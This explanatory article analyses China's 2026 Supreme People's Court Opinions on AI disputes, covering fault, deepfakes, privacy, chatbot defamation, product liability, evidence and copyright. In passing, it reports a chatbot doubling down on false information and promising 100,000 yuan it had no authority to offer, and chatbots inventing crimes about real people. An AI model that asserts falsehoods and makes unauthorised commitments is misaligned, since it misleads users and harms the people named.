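The facial recognition rules show that the SPC was willing to regulate a new technology through existing statutes shortly before a dedicated law arrived, but they are not evidence that the court was used to working without guidance from legislators. The Standing Committee had already reviewed the privacy bill in October 2020 and April 2021 and published both drafts, so members of the SPC's adjudication committee could read most of the coming law when they approved the rules on 8 June 2021.

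| | Facial recognition, 2021 | AI disputes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of SPC document | Judicial interpretation | Opinions |
| State of the dedicated law at publication | Bill reviewed twice | No bill before the Standing Committee |
| When the law passed | 23 days later | Not passed by early December 2026 |

Two examples are too few to establish a regular practice, and the table suggests that the second was the larger step. The first offers some reassurance to people who worry that court rules will remove the pressure for a statute, because the privacy law still passed on schedule. Officials have likewise kept promising an AI law since the Opinions came out. But in 2021 legislators could overrule the court within weeks, while judges in 2026 may apply the SPC's reading of the old statutes for years before the NPC votes on the same questions.

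## How does the Civil Code cover harm caused by AI?

The most important of those old statutes is the Civil Code. The NPC passed it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, but its rules cover fault, faces, voices, privacy, online platforms, defective goods and accidents with several causes. In Articles 3 to 11 of the Opinions, the SPC identifies what AI changes and tells judges how to apply these rules and a few from other statutes.

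### Who has to prove fault

Under Article 1165 of the Code, a person who harms someone else's civil rights through fault must pay for the damage. Fault includes both intent and carelessness, and the victim normally has to prove it. A statute can instead presume fault, which leaves the defendant to disprove it, or impose liability regardless of fault, as Chinese law does for people who handle explosives. Article 3 of the Opinions makes ordinary fault liability the rule for AI unless a statute does either.

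Judges could have worked this out from the Code, since Article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it. But the SPC seems to have wanted to curb a tendency to apply no-fault liability too readily, which is how Sun Haoliang reads Article 3 in Legal Daily. People's Daily defends the rule on policy grounds, saying that heavy liability at an early stage could deter companies from innovating. That is an argument about what the law should be, since Article 1165 applies equally to new and old industries.

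The statutory exceptions cover some of the commonest AI disputes:

| Type of harm | Main statute | What a victim seeking compensation must show |
|---|---|---|
| False statements by a chatbot; cloned faces and voices | Civil Code, Article 1165 | Fault, damage and a causal link |
| Misuse of personal information | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 69 | Damage from the misuse; the company then has to prove it was not at fault |
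| Defective products | Civil Code, Article 1202; Product Quality Law | A defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault |
| A car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | Road Traffic Safety Law | The accident and the damage; even a driver without fault can owe up to 10% |

Under Article 3, where fault does matter, judges should weigh the AI's autonomy and transparency, the setting in which it operated, and the size and reach of its risks. For developers and providers, they should consider which precautions the company took and which were technically possible. For users, they should consider how far the person could foresee and control the harm.

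Some of these factors can help either side. For example, high autonomy weakens the case against a user who could not control the system, but it may strengthen the case against the company that released it. The SPC does not say how much weight each factor should carry. In his Guangming Daily comment, Fang Jianzhong names the standard for judging fault as one of the points that are still hard to apply. Judges may turn to regulators' safety rules for a more definite standard.

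Zhao notes that the SPC does not treat AI as a responsible legal actor, and that a company or user cannot escape liability merely because a machine produced the harmful content.

### Faces, voices and the dead

Courts needed little new interpretation to apply the Civil Code to deepfakes. Deepfakes were already in the news when the NPC passed the Code, and Article 1019 prohibits violating a person's right to their likeness by forging it with information technology. Making, using or publishing someone's likeness also requires their consent, with exceptions such as news reporting.

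Article 4 of the Opinions applies this to digital doubles. If someone uses AI to turn another person's name or face into a recognisable virtual figure without consent, and then uses and publishes it, courts should support a claim by the person depicted. Article 4 is narrower on one point than Article 1019 of the Code, which also prohibits merely making the likeness. A woman who finds a deepfake of herself on a former partner's laptop, and cannot show that he used or published it, would do better to rely on Article 1019.

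The Code was harder to apply to voices. Its only sentence on them, in Article 1023, applies the rules on likeness by reference. It gives no test for when a synthetic voice counts as somebody's voice, so the Beijing Internet Court had to find one in the cloned-voice case of April 2024.

The claimant in that case, a voice actor surnamed Yin, had recorded audio for a media company. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software company, which used them to build a text-to-speech voice. An app then sold speech in that voice. The court found that listeners could connect the synthetic voice with Yin from its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. It also held that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to let others clone the voice. The media company and the software company had to pay 250,000 yuan in damages. The app's operator and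 the intermediaries did not, because they were not at fault.

Article 4 of the Opinions covers people whose voices became training material without their consent, and it uses almost the same test of timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. It doesn't mention publication, so on this point it is stricter than the rule on digital doubles. But some systems can imitate a voice from a short sample that a user supplies, without further training. A defendant might argue that such a sample is not training material, and the victim would then have to rely on the Code's one sentence about voices.

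Someone who uses a cloned likeness or voice to tell lies can also be liable for damaging the reputation of the person imitated or of someone else the lies are about.

For the dead, the SPC relies on Article 994 of the Code, which lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, likeness or reputation. Other close relatives can sue if no spouse, child or parent is alive. Article 4 of the Opinions applies this rule to unauthorised digital doubles that cause such harm, but it does not settle who may authorise a double on a dead person's behalf. If a daughter commissions a talking avatar of her dead father and her brother objects, a judge would have to decide whether the avatar was unauthorised.

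### Private lives and public traces

Article 1032 of the Code protects private information, spaces and activities, and the peace of a person's private life. However, an AI system can combine public information, such as someone's username, phone number and holiday photographs, to find a home address that the person had kept private. Chinese internet users call this kind of exposure "opening the box".

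Under Article 5 of the Opinions, it is an invasion of privacy to obtain someone's private information by using AI to track and analyse their public traces for the purpose of prying. Leaking the information or using it to harass the person also breaks the rule, but the official text requires neither. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* gives the impression that the culprit must also leak or exploit the information.

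The article is less useful against companies because it requires a prying purpose. A firm that assembles profiles to sell advertising could say it had no interest in anyone's secrets. Its victims would probably have a better case under the Personal Information Protection Law, where the firm would have to prove that it was not at fault.

That law is also the basis for Article 6, on training AI models. Under Article 27 of the law, a company may, within a reasonable scope, process personal information that is already lawfully public, unless the person expressly refuses. The company needs consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights. Article 1036 of the Civil Code has a similar rule. The legislators did not say whether copying millions of people's posts to train a model was within a reasonable scope.

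Under Article 6 of the Opinions, it generally does not infringe people's rights if it stays within that scope. People's Court Daily describes "reasonable scope" as a long-standing difficulty for judges, so the SPC adds some guidance:

- whether the processing is necessary and appropriate for what the model does
- what type of information it is, how sensitive it is, and how it could affect the person
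- the setting in which the person made it public, and the uses he or she could reasonably expect

A developer would have a much stronger case for using a clinic phone number that a dentist posted online than for using a patient's description of his depression in a support forum. Both people made the information public, but the dentist wants strangers to find hers, while the patient was writing about something sensitive for a small audience.

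The right to refuse offers limited protection, because few people know which of their posts are in a training set, and refusing after training cannot keep the information out of the finished model. One member of the SPC's adjudication committee hoped the document would make AI companies and courts more careful with personal information. The list of factors may have that effect, but the starting point favours developers. Article 6 covers only personal information, not an author's copyright in the same post.

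### When a chatbot invents a crime

Article 1195 of the Code covers harmful material that users post on online platforms. A person who finds a defamatory post can send the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The platform must forward the notice to the user who posted the material and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post. If it does not act in time, it shares liability with the user for the additional harm. Lawyers call this a safe harbour because a platform that acts promptly usually owes no damages.

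Chatbots don't fit this arrangement well. When one produces a false accusation, there may be no user who wrote it and no web page to take down, and the accusation may reappear in different words the next time someone asks. According to Sun, the SPC adapted the rule so that the victim's notice no longer has to include a web address, and the necessary measures now include stopping the chatbot from generating the content and blocking the prompts that produce it.

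When a generative AI service by itself harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights, Article 7 of the Opinions makes the provider liable for the resulting damage if it fails to act promptly on a valid notice. If a user maliciously tricks the system into producing the harmful content, the user is liable, and the provider can be too if it ignores a notice.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that Chen, a real accountant, went to prison for fraud. In March, Chen loses a client worth 50,000 yuan because of the claim. She finds out why and sends the provider a notice on 1 April, with an official certificate that she has no criminal record. The provider does nothing, and in May she loses a second client, worth 80,000 yuan.

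Her claim for the 80,000 yuan is strong if she can show that the client left because of the chatbot. The provider knew about the false statement and had a month or more to stop it. Article 7 does not set a number of days, so the outcome would be harder to predict if the delay were only three or four days. For the 50,000 yuan, she would have to show that the provider was already at fault in March. She could argue under Article 3 that it had neglected technically possible precautions.

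She might also use Article 1197 of the Code, under which a platform shares liability if it knew or should have known of a user's wrongdoing, even if no one notified it. People's Court Daily reports that the adjudication committee did not rule out applying this article to AI companies that ignore obvious infringements. The SPC left this point out of the Opinions, but the drafters addressed it in a commentary.

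The two well-known cases on AI hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) predate the Opinions. In the case the provider won, a man surnamed Liang asked an AI service in June 2025 about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was not. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

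The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise, because AI is not a legal person and the company had not authorised the offer. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, and therefore applied fault liability. The court found no fault because the company had warned users about errors and used technical methods to make answers more reliable. Liang also failed to prove that the false answer caused him any real loss.

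In the case the provider lost, the AI had hallucinated a criminal charge. People's Court Daily does not report the court's reasoning. Under the Opinions, a court could reach the same result if the provider had ignored a notice or had failed to take reasonable care in the first place.

Liang complained about receiving bad information, which did not damage his reputation the way a false criminal accusation damages the reputation of the person it names. Article 7 would not have helped him either, because its notice rule covers only personality rights. People who lose money by trusting a chatbot's advice must prove fault under the general rule, even if they have told the company about the error.

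Providers may also block too much. When a platform receives a complaint about a post, the user who wrote it can defend it under Article 1196 of the Code. A chatbot's answer often has no author to do this. A businessman convicted of fraud could complain about answers that mention his conviction, and the provider might find it cheaper to block all answers about him than to investigate.

### Orders to stop before a trial

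Chen could also have sought a court order before suing. Under Article 997 of the Code, a court can order someone to stop violating a person's personality rights, such as the rights to name, likeness, reputation and privacy. The applicant needs evidence that the violation is happening or about to happen, and that the damage would be hard to repair if the violation weren't stopped in time.

Article 8 of the Opinions applies this to AI because, according to People's Court Daily, people who fake faces and voices often hide their methods, while victims struggle to collect evidence, find nowhere to complain and face high legal costs. A fake video can spread in a day, so a lawsuit that ends months later does little to stop it. Fang says that before filing suit, a victim can ask the court to order a platform to delete or block the material. This is useful when the person who made the video is anonymous,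 because the platform may be the only party the court can reach.

Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua institute head, pointed out on China Central Television that the Code already provided for these orders, correcting some coverage that presented them as new. He added that courts should choose different measures for different situations and not go beyond what is necessary, which leaves platforms some room. The limit also matters for speech, because a judge who acts quickly will sometimes have heard only the applicant's side, and an order against a whole account would remove much more than one fake video.

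### Shoppers and faulty machines

Consumer protection needed the least adaptation. The Personal Information Protection Law already forbids companies to use automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Under Article 9 of the Opinions, a business that does this for the same goods or services must compensate customers for their losses. The loss is often small, and few people would go to court over the 40 yuan a regular customer loses by paying 320 yuan for a hotel room that others get for 280.

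Sellers who use fake celebrity pitches can owe more. Under the Consumer Rights Protection Law, a customer who proves fraud can claim three times the price on top of a refund, with a minimum of 500 yuan. If a seller fraudulently uses an AI-generated film star to sell a 200-yuan cream, the buyer can claim 600 yuan plus the refund. According to China Central Television's report on the Opinions, Article 9 supports these punitive damages when the impersonation amounts to fraud.

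Article 10 covers defective AI products, which fall outside the fault rule. A producer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Under Article 1203 of the Code, the victim can claim compensation from the producer or the seller. The Product Quality Law broadly defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property.

AI makes defects harder to identify because a machine may behave differently after learning from use, and its owner may control only part of what it does. Sun says judges should consider the product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself, and how much control the user has over it.

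In Sun's account, physical products such as self-driving cars come under product liability because they can injure people directly. Generative AI mainly produces information, so it stays under fault liability. Even for AI used in medicine or finance, high risk raises the provider's standard of care but does not remove the need to prove fault.

This dividing line is simple and matches the Hangzhou court's decision in Liang's case, but it can produce odd results. If a home-care robot gives a patient the wrong dose, the patient may be able to sue without proving fault. If a chatbot recommends the same dose and the patient takes it, the patient has to prove that the provider was careless. A robot that only gives the bad advice aloud falls between these two cases.

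Software updates are also a problem because the Product Quality Law has long excused producers for defects that did not exist when the product went into circulation. A car that becomes dangerous after an update may have had no defect when it was sold two years earlier. A court could treat the update as a new release, but Sun's list of factors does not resolve the question.

### Dividing the cost of a driver-assistance crash

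In February 2026, seven months before the Opinions, the SPC addressed drivers' liability for such accidents in five guiding cases. The cases concerned criminal liability for road safety violations, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). Drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on an assistance system. According to Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), this applies even to a person who leaves the driver's seat.

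The producer or seller of a defective car can still be liable when the driver is also at fault. Under Article 11 of the Opinions, if a vehicle defect and a driver's fault combine to cause the same damage, the victim can claim from the driver and from the producer or seller in one case. The SPC bases this on Article 1172 of the Civil Code, which covers people who act separately but cause the same harm. Each pays according to their share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are hard to determine.

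In a hypothetical case, a driver is looking at his phone with the driver-assistance system on. The system fails to recognise a stationary lorry because of a defect, and the crash injures a passenger who did nothing wrong. Her loss after any insurance payment is 1,000,000 yuan.

| What the court finds | Driver pays | Producer or seller pays |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was 70% responsible and the defect 30% | 700,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
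| Both contributed, but the shares cannot be determined | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

The producer and the seller count as one side here because they are liable for the same defect. The passenger can claim the 300,000 or 500,000 yuan from either, and those two can settle it between themselves afterwards.

The equal split applies only once the court knows that both causes contributed. The passenger still has to prove that the car had a defect. If she cannot, the producer pays nothing, even if the cause of the crash is uncertain. Shen calls the arrangement "shared between human and machine", but the money comes from the driver and the companies.

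The passenger also bears the risk that one side cannot pay. Under Article 1172, each side normally owes only its own share. If the driver owes 700,000 yuan but has only 200,000, the passenger cannot collect the missing 500,000 from the carmaker. She would be better off under Article 1171, which makes each party liable for the whole loss when each one's conduct alone was enough to cause all of it. Article 11 refers to Article 1172 "and other provisions", so a court could use Article 1171 in a suitable case.

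Carmakers therefore have mixed incentives to help establish the facts. A carmaker saves 200,000 yuan by producing driving data that show the driver was 70% responsible, but it saves the same amount if the data would show the car was 70% responsible and nobody can work out the shares. The company usually holds the data, so the rules on withheld evidence, in a later part of the Opinions, matter a great deal in these cases.

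China Central Television says the SPC wrote the combined rule for driver-assistance cars because current cases mostly involve them. If nobody is driving, there may be no human fault to compare with the defect. Someone injured by a driverless taxi would then depend mainly on product liability and the traffic law, which legislators wrote with human drivers in mind.

Article 11 also covers false or misleading claims about how automated or intelligent a car is. Buyers can sue the producer or seller under the Civil Code and the Consumer Rights Protection Law. If the claims amount to fraud, the producer or seller could owe three times the car's price, or 600,000 yuan for a 200,000-yuan car. Advertising may also affect who pays after a crash. A driver who believed a company's claim that the car could drive itself was probably less able to foresee the danger, and under Article 3 judges take that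 into account.

### How much of this is old law?

The SPC's description of its method, as making full use of existing laws, is accurate for some articles and too modest for others.

| Article of the Opinions | Already in the statutes | What the SPC adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fault liability as the default | Factors for judging fault in AI cases |
| 4 | Consent for likenesses; protection of voices and the dead | A test for cloned voices |
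| 5 | Protection of private information | Prying by combining public traces counts as an invasion of privacy |
| 6 | Use of public information within a reasonable scope | Factors for deciding when model training qualifies |
| 7 | Notices about what platform users post | The same procedure for content that no user wrote |
| 8 | Orders to stop violations of personality rights | Guidance on using them against AI fakes |
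| 9 | Bans on unfair automated pricing and on fraud | Very little |
| 10 | Liability for defective products | Factors for machines that learn |
| 11 | Division of liability between separate wrongdoers | Confirmation that this covers drivers and carmakers |

The additions in Articles 4 and 5 are modest. The Code protects voices and private information without listing every way to violate them, so a judge could have reached the same results without these articles, as the Beijing court did with Yin's voice. Article 6 involves more of a choice, because "reasonable scope" could be read strictly to exclude training a chatbot on posts from 2015, whose authors never expected that use. The SPC started from the position that training within that scope is generally lawful, which gave developers more security than the statute's words alone.

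Article 7 departs furthest from the Civil Code's text. Article 1195 of the Code presupposes a user who commits a wrong through an online service, but no such user exists when a chatbot invents a crime in response to an innocent question. The drafters acknowledged that they were reasoning by analogy, and argued that generative AI and traditional online services are highly similar in the parties involved, the values at stake and the circumstances. They presumably also considered that a provider cannot check every answer in advance, just as a platform cannot check every post.

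One weakness of the analogy is that a platform stores what other people have written, whereas an AI company builds and runs the system that composes the false statement. Sun himself points out that the harm arises when the model produces its output, so the usual remedy of deletion does not work. Opponents of a safe harbour could use the same fact to argue that a company should answer for its own system's words.

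How much this matters depends on how judges read Article 7. If they treat a notice as one way to prove fault, a provider that ignores a valid complaint is clearly careless, but victims can still prove that it was careless before then. Chen would be no worse off than under the Code, and her claim for the May loss would be easier. If judges instead treat notice as a condition for every claim, Chen would have no claim for the March loss, even if the provider had skipped cheap and obvious precautions.

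The first reading fits the statutes better, because Article 3 keeps the general fault rule and the committee left room for Article 1197. But Article 7 begins with an instruction to be cautious in holding providers liable, and a busy judge may find it simpler to ask whether the victim sent a notice. Who bears the losses that occur before anyone complains depends on which reading courts adopt.

The statutes also limit what the SPC could add. It could not make chatbot providers liable without fault, because Article 1166 requires a statute for that. It also could not create a compensation fund for victims or require AI companies to buy insurance. Legislators would have to change the law to spare people like Chen from having to prove how a provider's system went wrong.

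## What do the Cybersecurity Law and the Civil Procedure Law add?

Chen would rely on the Civil Procedure Law to get the provider's records. The Civil Code sets out what she has to prove, but not how to get the evidence. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, which the SPC also lists in its preamble, would help her much less, because they mainly set out companies' duties to the state.

The SPC has not explained why it listed each statute. In the text it released, the liability laws named in Article 3 include neither security law. The security laws probably support the Opinions' more general aims, such as the minimum level of safety in Article 2. The Cybersecurity Law is also the only one of the eight listed statutes with an article on AI itself.

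### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. Under the new Article 20, the state supports research on AI and algorithms and promotes building training data resources and computing power. It is also to "improve ethical norms for AI" and "strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision". Under the article's second paragraph, the state supports using AI to protect networks. The law firm Merits & Tree calls the amendment a milestone that gives later regulations, standards and enforcement a common legal basis (*人工智能月刊*, 2026).

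That may be true for regulators, who can now cite a statute when they write rules on AI. But Article 20 only commits the state to certain policies. It does not define AI, give developers specific duties or give an injured person a basis for a claim, so it cannot replace an AI law. It also supports both the growth of the industry and closer supervision, so it would not help a judge choose between Chen and the provider.

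The amendment shows that the Standing Committee can legislate on AI by revising an existing law, without waiting for a comprehensive AI law. The committee chose to state a general policy and did not address liability.

Other parts of the amendment have more force. According to Merits & Tree, lawmakers raised the maximum fine for operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, from 1 million to 10 million yuan, and added specific penalties for large data leaks. These fines go to the state, so a victim still has to sue for compensation.

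### What a civil court can take from the security laws

The older duties in the Cybersecurity Law are more useful in a lawsuit than its AI article. Companies that run networks must guard against intrusion, deal with security flaws and keep network logs for at least six months. Anyone who breaks this law and causes damage bears civil liability "in accordance with law", and the Data Security Law has the same provision. The judge must therefore find the conditions of liability in the Civil Code or another statute. Where the claimant must prove fault, a breach of a security duty is good evidence of carelessness.

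For example, an engineering firm might upload unpublished designs to an AI drafting service whose provider leaves its storage open to the internet, and a competitor might copy them. The designs are not personal information, so the firm cannot use the presumption of fault in the Personal Information Protection Law. But the Data Security Law requires companies that handle data to manage its security at every stage of handling and to fix weaknesses they discover. A judge could measure the provider's conduct against those duties, although the firm would still have to prove its loss and what caused it.

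The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, also requires businesses that broker data sales to ask where the data came from, check the identities of both parties and keep records. In a dispute over a training dataset, those records could show whether the buyer had reason to suspect it was stolen, but the law does not settle who owns the data.

Neither law helps Chen much. A chatbot can invent a criminal conviction without any break-in or leak, so a provider could meet all its security duties and still have been careless about false answers.

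### Getting evidence from the company

Under Article 67 of the Civil Procedure Law, parties must provide evidence for their own claims. This is difficult in AI cases because, as Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily, the provider holds the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), the training logs and the operating records. He argues that if courts strictly followed the traditional approach, victims' legal rights would be worth little in practice.

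The Opinions direct judges to three remedies:

- If a party cannot obtain evidence for objective reasons, the court can collect it.
- The court can order the preservation of evidence that might disappear. In urgent cases, a claimant can ask for this before suing.
- If a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court can presume that the other side's claim about it is true. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

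Judges could already collect evidence, order its preservation, and draw an adverse inference against a party that withholds it. The first two powers are in the Civil Procedure Law. The third comes mainly from the SPC's own earlier interpretations on evidence, so the SPC was building on its own rules as well as on the statute.

MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the Opinions clarify "evidentiary burdens". For most claims, they keep the burden of proof on the same party but make it easier to meet. In copyright cases, they shift part of the burden to the developer, as Li Jian, the SPC's chief intellectual property judge, explained in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026). The copyright owner must provide initial proof that the AI generated the disputed content and that it is substantially similar to the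 owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model operates. Li said this is because other people cannot obtain this evidence.

The same reason applies to someone a chatbot defamed, but Article 7 has no such rule. An illustrator suing over a copied drawing can therefore demand more from a developer than Chen can. The SPC may have been wary of going further because making providers prove they took enough care would come close to presuming fault, which the Civil Code allows only when a statute provides for it.

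### Technical experts

Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties, so a judge might tell a claimant without a lawyer that her screenshot may not be enough and that she can apply for the provider's records. Too much help, however, could make the judge look like the claimant's adviser.

For technical questions, according to People's Court Daily, Article 17 tells courts to make full use of four kinds of people:

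| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| People's assessors | Members of the public who sit alongside judges, some of them with technical knowledge |
| Appraisers | Specialists who give a formal opinion that counts as evidence |
| Expert assistants | Specialists whom a party brings to question an appraisal or explain technical points |
| Technical investigators | Court personnel who advise the judges on technology |

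Chinese courts already used technical investigators in intellectual property cases. These investigators can help a judge who does not understand how a model works, but the parties do not normally see their written advice, so mistakes in it are hard to challenge. All four also depend on access to evidence. An appraiser, for example, cannot assess test records that the company has not disclosed.

### Evidence that AI has produced

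The Opinions also tell judges how to examine new types of evidence. Sun mentions big-data analysis reports, blockchain records and AI-generated content, each with its own points to check.

A blockchain record can show that nobody has changed a file since a certain time, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. Judges should therefore check whether the data was authentic before it went onto the blockchain and whether the platform is reliable. The SPC already addressed this problem in its 2021 rules on online litigation.

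For AI-generated content, judges should consider how the user worded the prompt, how the wording affected the result, and whether repeated tests give consistent results. This makes sense when a party offers an AI system's analysis as evidence of a separate fact, such as the cause of a crash. If the system gives three different causes in three attempts, its answer is weak evidence.

The repeat test is less suitable when the output itself is the wrongful act. A chatbot may defame someone once and answer correctly the next time, because many models generate text partly at random or because the provider corrected the fault after a complaint. Failing to reproduce the false answer in court does not prove that the chatbot never gave it, so a reliable recording from the time is better evidence.

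Parties may also use AI to write their court papers, but they must disclose this and check the content, because AI systems sometimes invent laws and cases. Neither Sun nor People's Court Daily mentions a specific penalty for failing to disclose.

The consequences are clearer for someone who deliberately uses AI to forge evidence or bring a sham lawsuit. The court should dismiss the claim and punish the person. Under the Civil Procedure Law, it can fine an individual up to 100,000 yuan or an organisation up to 1 million yuan, and detain people for up to 15 days. Serious cases can lead to prosecution, including for the existing crime of false litigation, which carries up to seven years in prison.

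### How the records could decide Chen's case

Suppose the judge reads Article 7 as letting Chen claim the 50,000 yuan she lost in March, before she sent her notice, if the company was already careless then. Chen still has to prove that the company was careless, and the model is closed, meaning outsiders can use it but cannot inspect it.

Her former client gave her a screenshot of the chatbot's false answer. She does not know whether the company's testers had seen the chatbot accuse other real people of crimes, or whether the company had a filter for such answers. She needs the company's test reports, complaints and filter settings from before March. She should ask the court early to preserve these records, and she has to describe them well enough for a judge to order the company to produce them, although she has never seen them.

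| What happens to the records | Likely result for the 50,000 yuan |
|---|---|
| They show that the company knew of similar false accusations in January and did nothing | Chen can prove fault |
| They show careful testing and a working filter | Chen probably loses |
| The company has them but refuses without good reason to produce them | The judge may accept Chen's account of what they contain, and she may win |
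| The company never made or kept any | Chen probably loses unless she finds other evidence |

The chatbot's false statement and Chen's loss are the same in every row. Even if she proves fault, she still has to show that the client left because of the chatbot.

The last row is troubling because a company that keeps few records could be better off than one that keeps many. The six-month rule in the Cybersecurity Law does little to prevent this because it covers logs of network activity and security incidents, which need not include test reports or the chatbot's answers. The precautions a company took are among the fault factors in Article 3, so a judge could decide that releasing a chatbot without any testing was careless in itself. If the judge did, the company would lose much of the advantage of having no records.

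The company might object that its records contain trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, especially if the claimant is a competitor, but secrecy alone is a weak reason for refusing because the Civil Procedure Law already keeps such evidence out of open court. Chen also does not need the most sensitive material, the model's parameters. A judge could not work out from billions of numbers why the chatbot accused her, and her claim depends on what the company's staff knew and did.

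Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Chen could spend more than 50,000 yuan on a lawyer and an expert to read the records, and might reasonably give up the March claim even though she has a good chance of winning.

### Crimes committed with AI

Article 20 of the Opinions refers judges to existing crimes. People's Court Daily lists fraud, insult, defamation and offences against personal information. Article 20 also covers drivers who cause an accident after switching on driver assistance and using a device they fitted themselves to evade its monitoring, if their conduct amounts to a crime.

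There is no separate offence of misusing AI. If someone uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to transfer her savings, prosecutors must prove the ordinary elements of fraud.

Under Article 2, courts are to punish deliberate AI crimes severely but be cautious about innovative conduct in AI research and use. Sun understands this as a safeguard against using criminal law to interfere with technical trial and error. It does not help much with a business that sells a product it knows carries a risk.

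A case that began before the Opinions shows that judges can extend an existing offence to AI services. The app Alien Chat offered intimate conversations with AI characters, and many users' chats contained explicit sexual descriptions. A Shanghai court convicted its two main operators of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Both appealed, and a higher court heard the case on 14 January 2026, as Merits & Tree reported.

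The appeal raised the question of who had produced the material, since the users wrote the messages and the model wrote the replies. According to press accounts that the firm cites, the trial court relied on the regulators' interim measures on generative AI to treat "generating" as "producing". It also blamed the developers for lacking effective control over the model. A departmental rule helped the court interpret a crime, although ministries cannot create crimes. The court could defend this as only interpreting an ordinary word. The parties also disputed how far the prompts had caused the obscene replies, a technical question of the kind Article 17 is meant to help judges answer.

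The legislature could require AI companies to keep better evidence of crimes. On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published a draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment. It would require AI providers to detect and block users' criminal activity, keep records of it and report it to the authorities. Those records could help the victim of a deepfake find out who made it, but they would not help Chen if her client had asked the chatbot an innocent question.

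## How far do intellectual property statutes reach, and what was left undecided?

The NPC Standing Committee last amended the Copyright Law in 2020, about two years before chatbots and image generators became widely available. In Articles 12 to 16 of the Opinions, the SPC applies that law, along with the rules on patents, contracts and unfair competition, to what AI systems copy and produce. These articles settle many disputes, but they leave open whether copyright protects AI output and whether a developer may train a model on protected works without permission.

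### What the five articles settle

Article 12 covers AI output that infringes copyright. Judges should match each party's liability to its control and duty of care, as Li Jian explained in Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026). They consider the type of service, who supplied the training data, and each party's contribution to the content, precautions and earnings. Users infringe if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generated something substantially similar, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

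Suppose an illustrator named Luo sells drawings of a fox in a postman's uniform. A customer asks an image service for Luo's fox and prints the result on mugs. The customer knew of the drawings and is liable. The service is in a weak position if it trained the model on Luo's drawings itself and charges for each picture. Its position is stronger if it passes requests to another company's model and blocks the names of artists who complain. The SPC does not rank these factors, so two judges could reasonably divide the damages differently.

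The same article covers businesses that use AI to fabricate customer reviews or web traffic, or to make fake science videos using someone else's face. Courts should treat these practices as unfair competition.

Article 13 concerns open-source software, which anyone may use and change under the terms of a licence. Judges should consider the licence, the security measures and how much the developer disclosed, and reduce liability where appropriate. If a developer gives away a code module and openly explains its functions and security risks, a court may find the developer not liable at all when someone else uses it to infringe. The SPC's drafters explain, in commentary reported in the business news outlet Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), that such developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with the code.

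Shen Weixing summed this up on China Central Television as an exemption for open source, but the text is narrower. The full exemption covers code modules, and judges have discretion over whether to grant it. It is unclear whether a company that releases a whole trained model, as several Chinese AI companies do, would qualify. Users of open-source code still have duties. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, argues in Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) that the SPC in substance recognises the legal effect of open-source licences by telling judges to consider them.

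Under Article 14, an AI-related invention is eligible for a patent if it uses technical means that follow natural laws to solve a technical problem. The usual exclusions for illegal or immoral inventions apply, and a court should also refuse protection if no human made a substantive contribution. The inventor must be a person who contributed creatively to the invention's substantive features. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the patent office had already taken this position in guidelines that took effect on 1 January 2026, which forbid applicants to list an AI system as the inventor.

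Article 15 covers the performance of technology contracts, which already have a chapter in the Civil Code. Article 16 protects developers' rights in data that they lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed. People's Daily Online's *“说法”特别策划* (2026) illustrates this protection with a company that spent nearly three years collecting voice recordings and then found some of them available for download on another company's website. Copyright protects a dataset only if it qualifies as a work, for instance because someone selected or arranged the contents in an original way. A company with a plain collection of recordings would probably have to rely on the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

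Because Article 16 uses the word "lawfully," a developer that built its dataset by copying novels without permission can claim the article's protection only if that copying was legal. The SPC has not said whether such copying is legal.

### The Ultraman cases

Courts divided liability in much the same way before the Opinions. Their best-known cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee sued several AI platforms. In one case, decided by the Guangzhou Internet Court on 8 February 2024, the defendant ran a website with a chatbot and a drawing tool, and users who typed "Ultraman" received pictures of him (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*).

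The court held that the company had itself infringed copyright and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. The company had not warned users about infringement, offered a way to complain or labelled the pictures as AI-generated. The court also told it to block the relevant prompts. But the court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company was using another firm's model and had not trained it.

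In a later case in Hangzhou, users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to a platform to train small add-on models, which other users could use to draw him. The court found the platform liable for helping its users infringe, because Ultraman was famous, the platform profited from the service and it could have taken simple precautions. The platform was not treated as the direct infringer, since users had supplied the pictures. The court awarded 30,000 yuan in damages, and a higher court upheld the judgment.

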